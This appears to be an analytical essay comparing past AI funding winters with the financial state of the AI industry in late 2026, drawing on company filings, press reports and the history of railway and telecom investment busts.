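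At Carnegie Mellon, the Navlab group kept building self-driving vehicles after DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer by showing it camera images paired with a human driver's steering. In 1995 a later system steered a car for 98 per cent of a trip across the United States, while people worked the accelerator and brakes. DARPA and the Department of Transportation were the main sponsors. A Carnegie Mellon team won DARPA's race for driverless cars in 2007, and some of its members went on to Google's self-driving project.

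IBM also paid for two famous game-playing programs. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon (1992) learned backgammon by playing itself. After each move, it changed its estimate V of the previous position's value:

new V(previous) = old V(previous) + α × [V(current) − old V(previous)]

Here α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. After about 1.5 million games, a version of the program lost to a world-class player by only one point over 40 games. DeepMind used self-play in its Go programs more than two decades later. Deep Blue grew out of a student project at Carnegie Mellon and used special chips to examine about 200 million chess positions a second. Its methods had much less influence on later AI.

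### What the survivors had in common

Many of these projects depended on sponsors other than DARPA, including telephone and computer companies, health agencies and foreign governments. Speech recognition and Navlab are clear exceptions. Companies were not always more patient than governments. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on statistical speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon and IBM, joined an Exxon subsidiary in 1979, and Exxon left the business less than three years later. The Bakers then started Dragon Systems, which survived partly on DARPA contracts. Having several kinds of sponsor protected the field because they did not all withdraw at once.

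Measurable tasks helped speech and digit recognition, because a falling error rate is easy to explain to a sponsor. But Harpy lost its funding after meeting most of its written targets, while Pearl and the inventors of Prolog continued their work without a comparable score to report. A good score seems to protect research only when the sponsor has agreed beforehand how it will affect funding.

Low cost is a weaker pattern among the research that continued. A few people with ordinary computers could work on LSTM, but IBM's speech group needed mainframes and Navlab needed vehicles full of equipment. With small grants, Rosenblatt could keep working but could not build the large machine he wanted.

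Cheaper general-purpose computers better explain which research continued. Neural networks and statistical speech recognition could use extra computation and data directly, without anyone writing more rules. Deep Blue is a counterexample because it relied on custom chips, though chess programs on ordinary computers later overtook it. Expert systems also declined even though computers were getting cheaper.

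A new name helped some researchers avoid AI's bad reputation. Companies that had sold expert systems reused the basic idea in the 1990s as "business logic", and neural-network researchers often preferred "machine learning". The term "machine learning" was not invented for this purpose, however. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023) studies how pattern-recognition researchers understood machine learning as early as the 1950s. Many of them worked in engineering schools and had never belonged to mainstream AI. Bayesian networks, by contrast, spread under the name "AI". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave probability a central place in their 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the standard one.

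### What was lost

Haigh found no evidence that established AI professors left in large numbers after the 1980s boom. But grants became harder to get, which reduced opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. He writes in Communications of the ACM that combined conference attendance fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999, and fully recovered only in the early 2010s.

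Some losses are easier to identify. SRI gave up its mobile robot, Shakey, in the 1970s, and Peter Hart, one of its researchers, moved into expert systems. AT&T's 1996 split separated the researchers working on cheque reading from the people selling their work. Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, left AI to study how people use computers, but he had come to doubt his own methods, so his departure cannot be attributed solely to the cuts.

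Some good ideas also took years to become widely used. Paul Werbos described a version of backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, twelve years before the method became famous. If more people had been working on neural networks, someone might have noticed it sooner. AlexNet came 23 years after LeCun's 1989 paper on convolutional networks, but more grants would not have removed most of that delay, because AlexNet needed over a million labelled photographs and much faster chips.

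These examples are subject to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Suppose sponsors cancel six of ten equally promising projects at random, and two of the remaining four lead to something important. Historians would write about those two, and the cuts would seem harmless. At the same success rate, the six cancelled projects would have produced three more successes, which nobody would know to look for.

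Sponsors don't cancel projects at random, and if they usually cancel the weakest, the loss we can't observe is smaller. But they can also cancel valuable ones, as the history of neural networks shows. SRI and Widrow's group abandoned neural networks, which eventually became the basis of modern AI, and we know this was a mistake only because other people kept working on them.

### Whether progress slowed as much as funding

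On the few tasks with a long record, progress seems to have slowed much less than funding did, if it slowed at all. Belle, a chess computer from Bell Laboratories, reached master strength in 1983. Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. The speech recognition company Dragon demonstrated a program in 1990 that recognized continuous speech on a personal computer with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, according to National Research Council figures. By 1997 it was selling one with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. These milestones are too far apart to give yearly rates, but they don't suggest a stall during the worst years for AI companies.

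Other lines of research did stall, for different reasons. Work on training multilayer networks moved slowly in the 1970s, when it had few researchers and little money, and more funding might well have helped. But large expert systems failed to improve even while DARPA was spending more on them, so lack of money cannot explain that failure. A single figure for the speed of "AI progress" would hide this difference.

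The favourable evidence is also selective, because people keep long records mainly for tasks that continue to attract researchers. The effects of a funding cut can also take years to appear. The Bakers trained in DARPA's speech programme between 1971 and 1975, and their most successful product came out in 1997. Some of the progress of the 1990s therefore depended on earlier spending, and some of the damage from cuts made then may have appeared after 2000, when it would be hard to trace.

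Falling computer prices were probably the main reason progress could continue when funding fell. Suppose a laboratory's computing budget fell by 37 per cent between 1991 and 1996, as DARPA's information sciences budget did. If the price of computing halved every two years, a rough but reasonable assumption, the smaller budget would still have bought about three and a half times as much computing in 1996. Salaries did not fall in the same way, so a laboratory could not escape the cut entirely. But the makers of general-purpose computers had many customers outside AI, so their machines kept improving even when AI funding fell. AI research now uses so much computing power that a fall in AI spending could affect the chip industry, which would make this protection less reliable.

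## Checking whether the old causes are present in 2026

Five conditions made the earlier AI booms fragile: few funders, funding that depended more on promises than on sales, specialised hardware that cheaper machines could replace, products that customers had to work hard to maintain, and political pressure on budgets. By early December 2026, customers were paying far more for AI than in either earlier boom and had less maintenance to do. But much of the investment came from a small group of companies that buy from and own parts of one another, and American voters had begun to restrict data centres.

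### Sales and promises

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied in October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq. It therefore had to disclose its accounts in a registration statement, or S-1, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). American rules require an independent auditor to check the annual accounts in such a filing. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the accounts for 2026 are unaudited.

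OpenAI has not published accounts, so its figures in the table below come from the press. Its revenue and the lower estimate of its loss are from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The higher estimate is the Financial Times's, as repeated in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). OpenAI's commitments are from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a republished Wall Street Journal article. Anthropic's quarterly figures are from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and its commitments are from Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

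| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 47% | About 50% |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion |
| Purchase commitments, mostly for computing | $900.9 billion, partly running to 2045 | About $750 billion by the end of the decade |
| Kind of evidence | Unaudited accounts filed with the regulator | Press reports of investor presentations and unnamed sources |

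Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. After making an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, the company returned to a loss, which it blamed mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million.

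About $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was an accounting charge, so headlines about the loss are misleading. Anthropic had sold investors notes that they could exchange for shares, and the notes rose in value with the company's valuation. Accountants record that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Without such charges, the operating loss was about $1.3 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand.

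OpenAI depends much more on future sales. By the lower estimate of its loss, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, against Anthropic's $1.03. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relayed a report in The Information. Under the same plan, it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. If OpenAI spread its $750 billion of commitments evenly over four years, it would owe nearly $190 billion a year, far more than the revenue it expects in 2027. But it reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it has time to find the rest of the money.

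Its recent sales make that plan look harder to achieve. OpenAI promotes its annualised revenue, a projection of a year's sales from current subscriptions and recent usage. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company put this figure at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. At the end of November the figure was still about $50 billion, nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that customers' lukewarm response to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, was largely responsible.

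Even so, the market is very different from that of 1987. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take three or four days to match the inflation-adjusted sales of Lisp machines in their peak year. Government research contracts also supported many of the sales in the 1980s, whereas most of Anthropic's customers are businesses.

### What customers have to do, and what they get

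The upkeep that made many expert systems not worth using has mostly gone, because a company that uses a language model has no rule base to maintain. The company can switch to a better model when the supplier trains one, though its staff still have to connect the model to company records and check the results.

Suppliers now bear much of the cost of upkeep, mainly through their spending on computing. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 251 per cent of its revenue in early 2025 to 48 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Observer. It rose to 58 per cent in the third quarter. So far, this cost has fallen relative to revenue as the business has grown, whereas rule bases became harder to maintain as they grew. If computing costs started to grow faster than sales, customers would pay higher prices or suppliers would lose more money.

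Large companies have adopted the technology quickly. More than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the year to September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that, across all its customers, the number at that level rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. About 250 of them spent more than $10 million each.

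Anthropic reported that its existing business customers together spent about nine times as much in the latest quarter as a year earlier. Because 79 per cent of its revenue depends on usage, those customers were running the models and paying each time. A buyer of an expert-system shell could pay once, build a prototype and abandon it, so a sale in 1986 was much weaker evidence of use. But usage-based revenue can fall quickly, since a disappointed customer can use the model less.

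None of these figures shows that the customers profit from AI. A company may raise its spending because the models save it money, or because its managers fear falling behind, as many financial executives did when considering expert systems in 1986. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era* (Stringham, 2026), an opinion article, describes executives who handed out chatbot licences without a plan for using them. It also describes professional firms that cut the time needed to sort a new client's documents from as much as a week to less than a day. Stringham is a consultant who helps firms use AI, so the successes he describes are not a random sample.

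Stringham also cites a June 2025 forecast by Gartner, a research firm, that companies will cancel more than 40 per cent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and poor risk control. Agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They were much less capable when Gartner made the forecast, but customers in the 1980s gave up on expert systems for similar reasons. A high cancellation rate need not mean a bust, though. If 60 per cent of projects survive and each doubles its use of computing, total use still rises by 20 per cent.

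### Who supplies the money

In the 1960s one or two ARPA officials could put most of America's AI research at risk. In 2026 the money comes from paying customers, shareholders, lenders and the profits of very large technology companies. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Dan Ives, a usually optimistic analyst, who expects capital expenditure by hyperscalers and other big technology companies to "easily exceed $1 trillion in 2027". Alphabet, Google's parent, and some of the others can fund much of their spending from businesses that would survive an AI slump, such as search advertising.

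Research survived the earlier winters partly because its sponsors did not all withdraw at once. Today's funders are more numerous but less independent of one another. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI receive 86 per cent of what American businesses spend on language model APIs, Observer reports. The figure is approximate, since Menlo has invested in Anthropic and based its estimate partly on a survey. OpenAI is also a major customer of both Oracle and Nvidia. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and that nearly half of its revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

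### A circular deal

When a supplier invests in its own customer, some of the money may return to the supplier as sales. People call this circular financing. Anthropic made such an arrangement alongside its listing. Seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of its non-voting shares at the same price as the public, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. They were Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron, AMD and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Google's part works as follows:

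1. Google agreed to pay $10 billion for new shares, as did Nvidia, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic setează prețul pe acțiune între 70 și 78 dolari*.
2. Anthropic said it would use the proceeds of the share sales partly for computing and infrastructure.
3. Anthropic has promised to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud services, according to Rijo.
4. Google counts those payments as revenue. It also owns a stake in Anthropic that was already worth more than $100 billion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, and more computing may help Anthropic grow and raise the value of that stake.

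Google's $10 billion could cover only 8 per cent of what Anthropic has promised to pay it. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors, so the deal is far from a closed loop in which no outsider pays. The suppliers' money matters more over a shorter period. Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year to September 2027, and the seven companies' $26 billion would cover 37 per cent of that.

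The arrangement also means that if Anthropic's customers cut their spending sharply, Google would lose cloud sales while the value of its stake fell. The European Central Bank has warned that such mutual commitments and cross-ownership make AI debt even harder to assess, according to The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. In the 1980s, the government and private companies each took the other's spending as evidence that expert systems worked. Similarly, a cloud company's growing orders in 2026 may look like independent evidence of demand when the company has helped to finance the customer.

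Of the $895.4 billion in commitments that Anthropic disclosed on 2 November, about $213.8 billion depends on conditions or can be terminated, according to *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), a note by the investment firm AdValorem. One contract gives Anthropic the use of SpaceX's data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. InterCapital, another investment firm, notes that either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so a contract worth up to $45 billion may guarantee SpaceX less than $4 billion. The notice clause protects Anthropic in a slump but passes the risk to SpaceX, which would still own the equipment.

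### Borrowed money

The companies most exposed to a slump are the neoclouds, smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out computing for AI. They have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and have no large business outside AI with income to repay the loans if customers leave. Larger companies have also sought outside funding. Meta set out to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX arranged a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to Khaleej Times.

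By late November, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 had risen to almost 18 per cent, CNA (2026) reported. A bond's yield is the annual return for someone who buys it at the current price and holds it to maturity. It rises when the price falls, so a yield this high means buyers see a serious risk of default. CoreWeave does not have to pay 18 per cent on bonds it has already sold, but new lenders could demand something similar. At that rate, a new loan of $1 billion would cost $180 million a year in interest, compared with $90 million at 9 per cent.

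Debt is an important difference from both earlier episodes. A laboratory that lost its grant had to lay off staff, but it did not have to repay the grant. A company that has borrowed to build cannot wait for better times, because it owes interest even while its computers stand idle. If it fails, its creditors may sell the equipment cheaply, which could lower the prices its competitors can charge.

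### Special chips and cheaper substitutes

Low sales kept Lisp machines behind mass-market hardware, but the makers of AI chips in 2026 do not have this problem. According to InterCapital, Nvidia dominates the market but competes with chips that Google and Amazon designed for their own data centres, and Anthropic runs its models on all three types.

A cheaper substitute could still ruin whoever owns the older chips. If a competitor could supply the same computing for half the price, a neocloud that had borrowed to buy Nvidia hardware would have to lower its rents but would still owe the same debt. AI companies that need computing would benefit, unless they had locked themselves into long contracts at the old price. Some of Anthropic's contracts run to 2045, so the buyer may now carry part of the risk that destroyed the Lisp machine makers.

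In the autumn of 2026 there was little sign of a glut of computing. Anthropic said that computing on short-term contracts cost significantly more than comparable computing on multi-year ones, and it bought $5 billion worth anyway. Buyers rarely pay such a premium when suppliers are struggling to sell. If the premium disappeared, that could be an early warning of a glut, but it could also mean that suppliers had caught up with demand that was still growing.

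### Voters and data centres

The politics have changed more than any other condition. In the 1970s Congress restricted what research the Pentagon could pay for. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, American voters gave the Democrats both houses of Congress, and they elected many candidates and approved many local measures that aimed to limit data centres. Their complaints included the strain on electricity and water supplies. Many of these voters might agree that AI works very well, whereas the officials who cut AI funding in the past did not think so.

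UBS, a Swiss bank, estimated that possible construction pauses put at risk about 30 per cent of the US data-centre capacity due to open in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Ives, who was less pessimistic, thought at least 10 per cent of the 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centres would never go ahead and up to 20 per cent might face a much longer regulatory process. Both forecasts came within days of the vote, before anyone knew what the new legislators would do.

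A limit on construction is closer to a deliberate pause than to a winter, because it stops people who still want to invest. It would probably send some of the money elsewhere. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, said after the election that every hyperscaler was considering whether to build outside the United States. Companies that already own data centres might gain if new ones became scarce. But a neocloud whose lenders expect rapid growth would be in trouble if it couldn't get permission to build, so a political limit could still cause a financial collapse.

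### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index weighted towards technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026. AI shares began to fall soon afterwards, and the selling accelerated after the elections. On 5 November an index of chip makers fell by as much as 11.2 per cent in a day. By then CoreWeave and Nebius had each lost at least half their value since the record, according to The Korea Times. AI shares then recovered briefly, and CoreWeave gained 24.7 per cent in one day (Choe 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*).

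Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November, during this turmoil. The company had sold them for $83 each, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. That price valued it at more than $1.4 trillion, counting employees' options and similar rights. Earlier in the autumn, investors had talked of a valuation of about $2 trillion. The day after the listing, the Nasdaq fell 5.28 per cent and lost its remaining gains for the year. Seven of the largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in value in about six weeks, according to an AFP analysis in The Standard.

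Prices reached their low on 25 November. The Nasdaq-100, which tracks the exchange's largest non-financial companies, was briefly 20 per cent below its October record, and the chip index was more than 43 per cent below its June peak. Anthropic's share price fell to $73.85. The cost of insuring against default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave also reached record levels, according to CNA.

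The rebound was just as abrupt. Anthropic's shares reached $106.45 on 30 November, according to Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026), a Greek report on the day's trading, and by 3 December they were 45 per cent above their listing price. The Nasdaq ended November down only 3.8 per cent. Anyone who took the 25 November low as the start of an AI winter would have had to reconsider within a week.

Commentators blamed the selling on the elections, the cost of debt and trouble at Nvidia, and the dates help to separate these causes. The selling began four weeks before the elections, so they can't have started it, though they clearly made it worse. Interest rates had been rising since late summer, which hurt companies that depended on loans. OpenAI's lower revenue figure also emerged in October, about when the selling began. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in mid-November, and the company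 had rehired him by 25 November. Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* notes that the rally after his return soon faded. His departure disturbed the market but is poor evidence about demand for chips.

### Prices, earnings and spending plans

Share prices had fallen much further than earnings forecasts by the end of November. Analysts expected technology companies' profits to grow by 40.3 per cent in 2027, and investors' worries had not yet led to broad cuts in forecasts, according to Business Insider Japan's *急落を経て株価が反発。「サンタクロース・ラリー」を先取りする投資家も*. HPE and Dell, which make AI servers, both raised their outlooks during the sell-off, but HPE's shares fell 16.3 per cent on 24 November and Dell's fell 5.7 per cent the next day. OpenAI's missed target was the most important exception, because its suppliers have included its promised orders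 in their plans.

Planned spending had not fallen either, though some people expected it to grow more slowly. Anthropic's commitments rose by $5.5 billion between its filings of 2 and 10 November. Ives moved his forecast for the peak in the growth of technology companies' capital spending from 2028 or 2029 to 2027, but he still expected the spending itself to increase. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to fall to about $667 billion or less by 2029 to count as an investment bust, so slower growth alone would not qualify.

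Professional investors were more worried than the analysts. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, the share who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points, according to Stringham. Fifty-two per cent expected at least one of the largest providers of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months. The managers had also reduced their own technology holdings. In one month, the gap between the share holding more technology stock than their benchmark and the share holding less fell from 37 points to 12, the largest monthly drop since June 2006.

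Such surveys record mood better than they predict budgets, and fund managers who have just sold technology shares have reason to expect bad news. But steady spending in December 2026 is also weak evidence about 2028, because companies ordered much of the current construction months or years earlier, when money was easier to raise. Symbolics was signing ten-year leases in 1986, shortly before its sales began to fall.

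Falling prices can eventually reduce spending by making it harder to raise new money. This was already happening at OpenAI, which cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion. Anthropic, which had stronger sales, raised tens of billions of dollars in the same weeks. So investors were still willing to finance AI, but they had become choosier about which companies.

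### How a fall would spread

The main evidence that 2026 is unlike 1987 is that customers are buying AI and using it repeatedly. Those sales could also survive a change of hardware or the failure of a supplier, because customers want the models and care little about which chips run them. Even if share prices fell sharply, AI would still be a large industry with paying customers, which neither the laboratories of 1973 nor most of the start-ups of 1987 had.

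The worry is that merely disappointing sales could reduce investment across the industry. Suppose Anthropic's revenue fell by a third from its third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, to $45 billion. It would still face $70.7 billion in expected contract payments by September 2027. It had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, before its listing, so it could pay for some time. But it would have good reason to stop signing new contracts and to use the exit clauses in old ones. Cloud companies would then have fewer orders to justify their building plans, and would buy fewer chips. Neoclouds would need new loans just as lenders became most afraid to lend to them.

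The failures of the 1980s could not have spread losses this widely, because AI was a minor part of the computer market. A downturn in 2026 would start from a much stronger customer base but do much more damage to the companies that supply those customers. It could happen without the technology failing, since railway and telecoms companies went bankrupt while use of their networks was growing.

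## Comparing AI winters with other investment busts

The AI winters were mainly losses of research funding, whereas the boom of 2026 is mostly private spending on buildings and machines. *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*, in The Business Times, reports that the four largest hyperscalers are on course to spend about $700 billion on capital assets in 2026. A forecaster could reasonably argue that cancelled grants are a poor reference class for such a boom, and look instead at times when private investors built an expensive network before anyone knew how much customers would use it. The usual examples are Britain's railways in the 1840s and American telecoms in the late 1990s. AI has also had smaller busts since 2020.

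### Britain's railways in the 1840s

Private individuals paid for almost all of Britain's early railways, whereas governments elsewhere helped to finance theirs. Promoters needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament authorised is a rough measure of speculation. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, reports that authorised mileage rose from 91 miles in 1843 to 4,538 in 1846 and fell to 8 in 1850.

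Subscribers to British railway shares paid a 10 per cent deposit and owed the rest in instalments, known as calls, if Parliament approved the line. Someone with £5 could therefore take a £50 share and hope to sell it at a profit before the first call. Share prices more than doubled between 1843 and the autumn of 1845. The share index in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) peaked on 8 August 1845 and fell 66 per cent to its low on 19 April 1850.

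Construction followed a different course, as these figures from Odlyzko's 2010 paper show.

| Year | Railway investment | Miles in service | Revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | £4.8 million | 2,044 | £4.5 million | £2,202 |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2,441 | £6.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 3,945 | £8.4 million | £2,129 |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 6,032 | £11.4 million | £1,890 |
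| 1851 | £9.9 million | 6,890 | £14.4 million | £2,090 |
| 1856 | £9.0 million | 8,707 | £22.0 million | £2,527 |
| 1860 | £10.9 million | 10,433 | £26.4 million | £2,530 |

Railway investment in Britain peaked in 1847, two years after railway share prices, at about 7 per cent of GDP. It fell 44 per cent in two years, enough to count as an investment bust, and 77 per cent in four. In 1860 it was still a quarter of its peak. Large-scale building returned in the 1860s, when another mania added about as much track as the mania of the 1840s, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022).

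Railway companies kept building because they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it for nothing. Subscribers also had to keep paying instalments on their shares after the price had dropped. Construction spending was at a record high two years after share prices peaked, so steady capital spending in the weeks after the 2026 sell-off is not very reassuring.

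People used the railways more every year. Revenue more than doubled between 1845 and 1851, but the length of track nearly tripled. Revenue per mile fell 27 per cent between 1845 and 1848 and did not recover until 1856. Odlyzko's later work gives higher figures and a steeper fall. Building the lines also cost 50 to 100 per cent more than the £20,000 a mile that promoters had typically promised.

*The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) gives the East Anglian Railway as an extreme case. Its promoters expected to spend £764,400 and earn a yearly profit of £58,506 on revenue of £93,074, a return of 7.7 per cent. By the end of 1848 the company had spent £1,247,382 on a shorter network than planned, and in 1855 its revenue was only £46,694. If running costs took the share of revenue that the promoters had expected, the profit was about £29,000, a return of 2.4 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent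 on British government bonds.

The bust is hard to blame on amateurs. Campbell and Turner found that women and clergymen, the stock examples of naive investors, subscribed 1.2 per cent of the capital, while merchants supplied 30.7 per cent. The presence of experienced investors in AI is therefore little protection against a bust.

A bust does not always mean that investors were wrong. The railway mania of the 1830s looked like a failure for several years, and investment fell 41 per cent between 1839 and 1841. But Odlyzko (2010) argues in *This time is different* that it was eventually profitable. That success also encouraged investors to ignore warnings in the 1840s.

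### Telecoms and dot-coms, 2000–02

The Nasdaq Composite first closed above 1,000 in July 1995 and reached 5,048 on 10 March 2000. By 9 October 2002 it had fallen 78 per cent, to 1,114, according to Fox Business' *Milestones for the Nasdaq composite*. It took just over fifteen years from the 2000 peak to set a new record, as AP's *Nasdaq sets record high, 15 years after dot-com bubble* (2015) reports, and by then the index contained a very different set of companies.

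Telecoms companies did much more of the building than the dot-coms, which are the best-remembered failures. Doms, in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, puts capital spending by listed American telecoms providers at $47 billion in 1995 and $121 billion in 2000. Spending fell 25 per cent in 2001 and reached $49 billion in 2002, 60 per cent below the peak. It recovered only to about $55 billion in 2003. Census Bureau data show a drop of just 7 per cent in 2001, though Doms suspects they understate the decline.

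The decline was much milder for information technology as a whole. Business spending on computers, software and communications equipment fell about 17 per cent in 2001, and by the end of 2003 it was within 4 per cent of its level three years earlier. Telecoms therefore had an investment bust by the definition used here, but the wider category did not. Doms estimates that telecoms companies accounted for more than two-thirds of the 2001 decline. A forecaster of an AI bust also has to choose which spending to count, since data-centre builders could halve their spending while customers spent more than ever on AI software.

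The builders had overestimated demand. Internet traffic doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, but afterwards only about once a year. Over three years, doubling every four months multiplies traffic by 512 and doubling every year multiplies it by eight, so a company that planned for the faster rate would have built 64 times too much capacity. In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the crash of 2000 to investors discovering that existing and planned capacity greatly exceeded traffic. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, add that new technology and new regulation had made the market unusually hard to forecast.

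Telecoms spending fell sooner after the share-price peak than railway spending had in the 1840s, and debt is a likely reason. Railways could demand the next instalment from their shareholders, but telecoms companies had to persuade lenders to make new loans. The telecoms industry's debt peaked at $306 billion in 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Suppliers had also lent money to their customers. In *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, Chi Onwurah recalls that the equipment maker where she worked as an engineer often gave buyers the money to buy its products. She remembers that the first big sign of trouble came when American Express suspended the company's credit cards, months before the company filed for bankruptcy.

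Internet traffic kept growing at close to its earlier rate throughout the bust, according to Odlyzko's 2003 paper *Internet Traffic Growth*. The bust ruined companies that owned the network but did not reduce its use.

### Busts within modern AI

Self-driving cars went through a boom and bust around 2021. In 2016, Ford said it would introduce a driverless car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021. In 2022, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the self-driving company they had backed. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, lost more than $10 billion in total. Investment in the sector, in 2025 dollars, fell 85 per cent, from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, and then rose to $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

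These figures come from *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies that the Chinese business site Huxiu republished from the WeChat account Dongcha Beating on 3 December. The recovery helped very few of the original companies. Cruise received the largest share of the sector's funding between 2016 and 2021, at 23 per cent, while Waymo received 68 per cent between 2024 and 2026.

Private investment in AI as a whole also fell, from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, according to Huxiu, which cites Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report. This 28 per cent drop came after interest rates rose and technology shares declined, and it is slightly too small to count as an investment bust. By 2025 the total had risen to $344.7 billion.

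Dongcha Beating concludes that investors abandon particular themes but rarely leave AI. Funding for computer vision fell 67 per cent in the two years after 2020, and funding for medical AI fell 75 per cent in the two years after 2021. Meanwhile, the companies building the most advanced general models raised $1.1 billion in 2022 and $18 billion in 2023. In 14 of the paper's 84 year-on-year comparisons, each covering a single theme, funding fell by more than half.

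This count is useful, but its method has weaknesses. The study has not been peer reviewed. It draws its companies from industry rankings, stock-exchange lists and databases of failed firms, so it probably under-represents obscure ones. The boundaries between themes are the compilers' own, and in a small theme one large deal can make the following year look like a crash. The claim that total investment never halved in a single year rests on AI Index figures that begin in 2013, when deep learning was already advancing quickly. Those figures therefore miss the late 1980s, which the study itself treats as a real winter. It reports that attendance at AAAI's conference fell by 74 per cent, from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

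The figures also leave out most of the money now at stake. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* notes that a similar series excludes debt, listed companies and the cost of data centres. Hyperscalers could therefore halve their data-centre construction without directly affecting such a series.

Investors would also find it harder to move money between AI sectors in 2026. By Huxiu's figures, developers of the most advanced models raised $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of the year. Self-driving, AI chips and AI drug discovery together raised about $43 billion. If investors took half their money out of the model developers, the other three sectors would have to grow more than fourfold to absorb it.

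### Which class fits best

The table compares these episodes with AI in 2026. A dash means that none of the sources gives a usable figure.

| Episode | Main funders | Main assets and useful life | Revenue | Debt | Fall in yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, late 1980s | Government, corporate buyers, start-up investors | Research, software, workstations; a few years for the machines | About $200 million a year for Lisp machines | Grants needed no repayment | 18% in one year for DARPA's basic AI research |
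| Railways, 1840s | Individual shareholders | Track; decades | 19% of investment in 1847 | Some, but mostly shares | 44% in two years, 77% in four |
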